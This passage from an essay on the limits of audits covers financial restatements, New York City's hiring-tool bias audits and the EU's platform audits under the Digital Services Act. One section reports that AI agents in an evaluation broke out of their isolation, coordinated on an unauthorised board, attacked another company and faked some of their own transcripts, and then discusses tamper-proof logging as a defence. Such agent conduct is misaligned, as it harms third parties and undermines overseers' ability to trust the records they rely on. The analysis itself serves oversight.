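The same researchers and Biyu Wu later examined 659 companies that announced restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015) gives the counts, from which the shares follow:

| What the company reported | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A material weakness before the restatement | 134 | 20% |
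| No weakness before, but one afterwards | 314 | 48% |
| No weakness before or afterwards | 211 | 32% |

Some companies in the last group may have had sound controls, since a company can restate its accounts after a reasonable but mistaken reading of a difficult rule. Excluding that group, 134 of 448 companies, or 30%, gave a warning in time.

That is a poor record, but the audits may have caught more than 30% of weaknesses, because the sample contains only companies whose accounts went wrong. It leaves out every weakness that someone found and fixed in time. Suppose 1,000 companies have a serious weakness. Auditors find 600 of these, and 500 of the companies fix the problem at once. That leaves 100 companies with a reported weakness and 400 with an unreported one. If half of each group later restates, there are 50 restatements with a warning and 200 without. Only 20% of the restating companies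 had reported a weakness, although the auditors had found 60% of all the weaknesses. Nobody knows whether the real figures are similar, because successful repairs leave no restatement to count.

The 2015 study also found, according to the American Accounting Association, that restating companies were more likely to be penalized if they had previously reported weak controls, even among cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. This is probably because managers who have reported a weakness cannot easily claim later that they didn't know about it. If the fictional bank's auditor found that the loan agent misreads some bank statements, the managers would likewise have to choose whether to record the fault. A written record would help the bank fix it, but a borrower's lawyer could use that record against the bank. The Federal Reserve's newer rule gives managers a reason to record it, because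 examiners normally go easier on weaknesses that a bank finds and starts to fix itself.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools each year for differences in outcomes by race and sex. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tools.

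For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The researchers could not conclude that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two shops rank applicants with identical software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%. The other gives the score 35% and the interview 40%. Only the first shop needs an audit, even if both reject the same people. Neither has to file its reasoning with the city. The study calls the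 result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, fell outside it or used no such tool.

Employers also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Publishing a bad result gives potential claimants evidence, and a discrimination case could cost much more than the maximum fine, which is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

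These audits usually measure the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. In the audits that the students found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of 116 audits, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both results can be right because each audit covers many groups. If 4% of ratios are low and an audit reports 15 independent ones, the chance of at least one low ratio is 1 − 0.96^15, or about 46%.

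Missing data makes even these results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the example above had 50 more applicants of unknown sex, all of them women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could in principle be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% could be.

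Some audits under Local Law 144 revealed little about the tools they tested. The law allows artificial test data when an employer has too few real cases, and one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores would be expected to look fair however the tool treats real applicants. Employers may also pool data with other users of the same software, so a company's published audit may contain few or none of its own applicants. The law also doesn't set a pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might violate other laws.

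New York City mostly waited for complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, but candidates can hardly complain about a tool they do not know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit judged the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The city had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

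The state repeated the city's review and found that the control had barely worked. Some of the 17 cases may turn out to be lawful, but nearly all of them would have to be for the city's review to look adequate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. By the time the Comptroller reported, the law had been in force for more than two years, and rejected candidates had no practical way to find out whether a tool had treated them unfairly.

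### The EU's yearly audits of large platforms

Platforms have much less say in whether the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to them. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines that about 10% or more of the EU's population use each month, and each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The detailed rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. Auditors check whether platforms meet duties such as explaining decisions to remove users' posts, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content.

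KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself.

| | Reports from 2024 | Reports from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

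The overall opinions look alarming even though the opinions on individual obligations look good, mainly because a platform has so many obligations. If an auditor tests 50 and each has a 6% chance of a negative opinion, about 95% of platforms will get at least one. An overall "negative" is therefore a poor measure of how serious the problems are.

The fall in negative opinions on single obligations also does not necessarily mean that platforms complied better. The three percentages add up to 100, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor tests 100 obligations and finds ten failures, the failure rate is 10%. If the next year's auditor declines to judge eight of those ten and nothing else changes, the rate drops to 2 out of 92, or about 2%, even though the platform has fixed nothing.

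*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), was the only auditor in that round to give negative opinions on the risk duties. For instance, FTI criticised X for failing to assess how its recommendation system affects the risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission was still investigating the same duties, and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. By KPMG's count, X then received no negative opinions on single obligations, but BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the investigations.

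BDO was following guidance from an industry group that includes several large audit firms. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. In the first round, auditors relied on this reasoning to give no opinion on the main risk duties of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists 14 provisions on which Facebook's auditor, EY, gave no conclusion, although EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. He finds no legal basis for these omissions. An auditor takes a risk when it publishes an opinion that the regulator may contradict, but it could still report the evidence it had collected and say what was missing.

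The most recent case concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which users had seen billions of times. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out evidence that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of these advertisements. The Commission says the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. EY had expressed no conclusion on Meta's duties to assess and reduce such risks in its 2024 audit, and KPMG reports that auditors again could not conclude on these duties for several social media platforms in 2025. The auditors did not wrongly approve Meta's work on these risks, but they gave the public no conclusion about it while the advertisements kept running.

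Auditors also avoided judging the platforms' algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY said it gave no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems, because such systems may not work as intended. This is an odd reason, since finding such failures is much of an auditor's job. Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. EY did compare YouTube's recommendation code with YouTube's public description of it, but a user learns little from this about whether the system promotes dangerous videos.

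The criteria were often thin too. For Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions of vague words. Meta had defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. That may be reasonable, but EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so nobody independent had assessed it. FTI did better in at least one place, where it used standard readability tests to check whether X's terms were clear and published the benchmark.

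In the second round, auditors most often gave negative opinions on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to appeal. They did so in 43% of the audit reports. An auditor can test this duty with a sample of user reports and their timestamps. The duties on systemic risk are much vaguer and drew an unusually high number of "positive with comments" opinions. Auditors were probably more willing to fail a platform when they had something definite to measure, since it seems unlikely that platforms are much worse at sending messages than at managing risks to children and elections.

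The latest round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, so it has no reliable totals yet. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

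These audits will soon cover ChatGPT. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026. If its auditor also declines to give an opinion on algorithmic systems, the audit will cover very little of the product, because nearly everything a user sees comes from the model.

### When the audited system can change the evidence

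In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The isolation OpenAI had relied on to contain the agents failed. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

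Much of what outsiders know comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR took no payment. It states that OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. The agents seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

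The investigation is good evidence that outsiders with access can quickly reconstruct a complicated failure, but it came after the harm, and six days were too few to settle everything. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible, and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR says this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts first, which would at least let other developers check their own isolation.

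About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. If an agent can write to the place where its records are stored, its transcripts are closer to the agent's own account of what happened than to the neutral record that auditors usually take them for.

Sampling does not solve this. Suppose the bank's auditor reads the loan agent's records for 149 random approvals and finds no errors. Normally this would support an error rate of no more than 2%. But if up to 7% of the records could be false, and each false record hides an error, the true rate could be as high as 9%. A sample ten times larger would reduce only the 2%.

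The auditor needs a record that the agent does not control, as when checking a log for missing entries. A separate system can record each of the agent's actions as it happens, in storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. The auditor then compares this record with the agent's own transcript and treats any difference as a finding, even if the loan was sound. The auditor also has to test the agent's permissions, because an agent that can obtain an administrator's password could change a "read-only" log.

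Isolation needs the same kind of test. A diagram of 1,200 separate environments is evidence only of the design. An auditor could try to pass a harmless message from one environment to another and search network records for connections that should not exist. The message test covers only the routes the auditor thinks of, and many agents working for days may find others. Continuous monitoring from outside the environments is therefore a better control than a single inspection before the evaluation starts.

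### Does audit fail, or did these audits have weak rules?

A pessimist can argue that if audits worked anywhere, they would work for company accounts, where auditors are licensed and have detailed standards, good access and decades of practice. Yet of the companies that restated their accounts and eventually admitted a weakness, at least two-thirds had not reported one beforehand. AI auditors have a harder subject and less agreement on criteria, so it would be surprising if they did better.

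Others blame the terms on which these auditors worked. New York let employers decide whether they were covered, set no pass mark and seldom checked compliance. The EU did not let platforms decide whether they were covered, but it let them choose their auditors and let the auditors skip duties under investigation. If this explanation is right, audits of the same organisation should produce different results when the auditor or the rules change.

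Three comparisons all suggest that auditing can work under some rules. When the city and the state examined the same 32 companies, the city found one problem and the state found at least 17. FTI judged X's risk management and found failures, while BDO reached no conclusion. In Gujarat, the only case with random assignment, pollution auditors reported far more truthfully under the new rules. The first two comparisons are rough, because the state's 17 cases are only potential violations and X may have changed some of its practices between the two audits.

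The comparisons support better rules for finding problems, but offer less guidance on fixing them. X ignored its first auditor, Pornhub ignored FTI twice, and JPMorgan's trading office broke its risk limits before its losses grew very large. In such cases a more skilled auditor would have added little, because somebody already knew about the problem and did not act. An auditor's finding needs a consequence, such as a fine or an automatic restriction on the model until the organisation fixes the fault.

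The pessimist is right that none of this evidence shows that an AI audit has prevented harm, since that would require a comparison with similar organisations that had no audit. New York City delayed the start of Local Law 144 twice, and could have used one of those delays to set up such a comparison by applying the law first to a random half of the employers that use hiring software. If the gap between groups' selection rates had then narrowed faster at the audited employers than at the others, the city would have known that the audits did some good.
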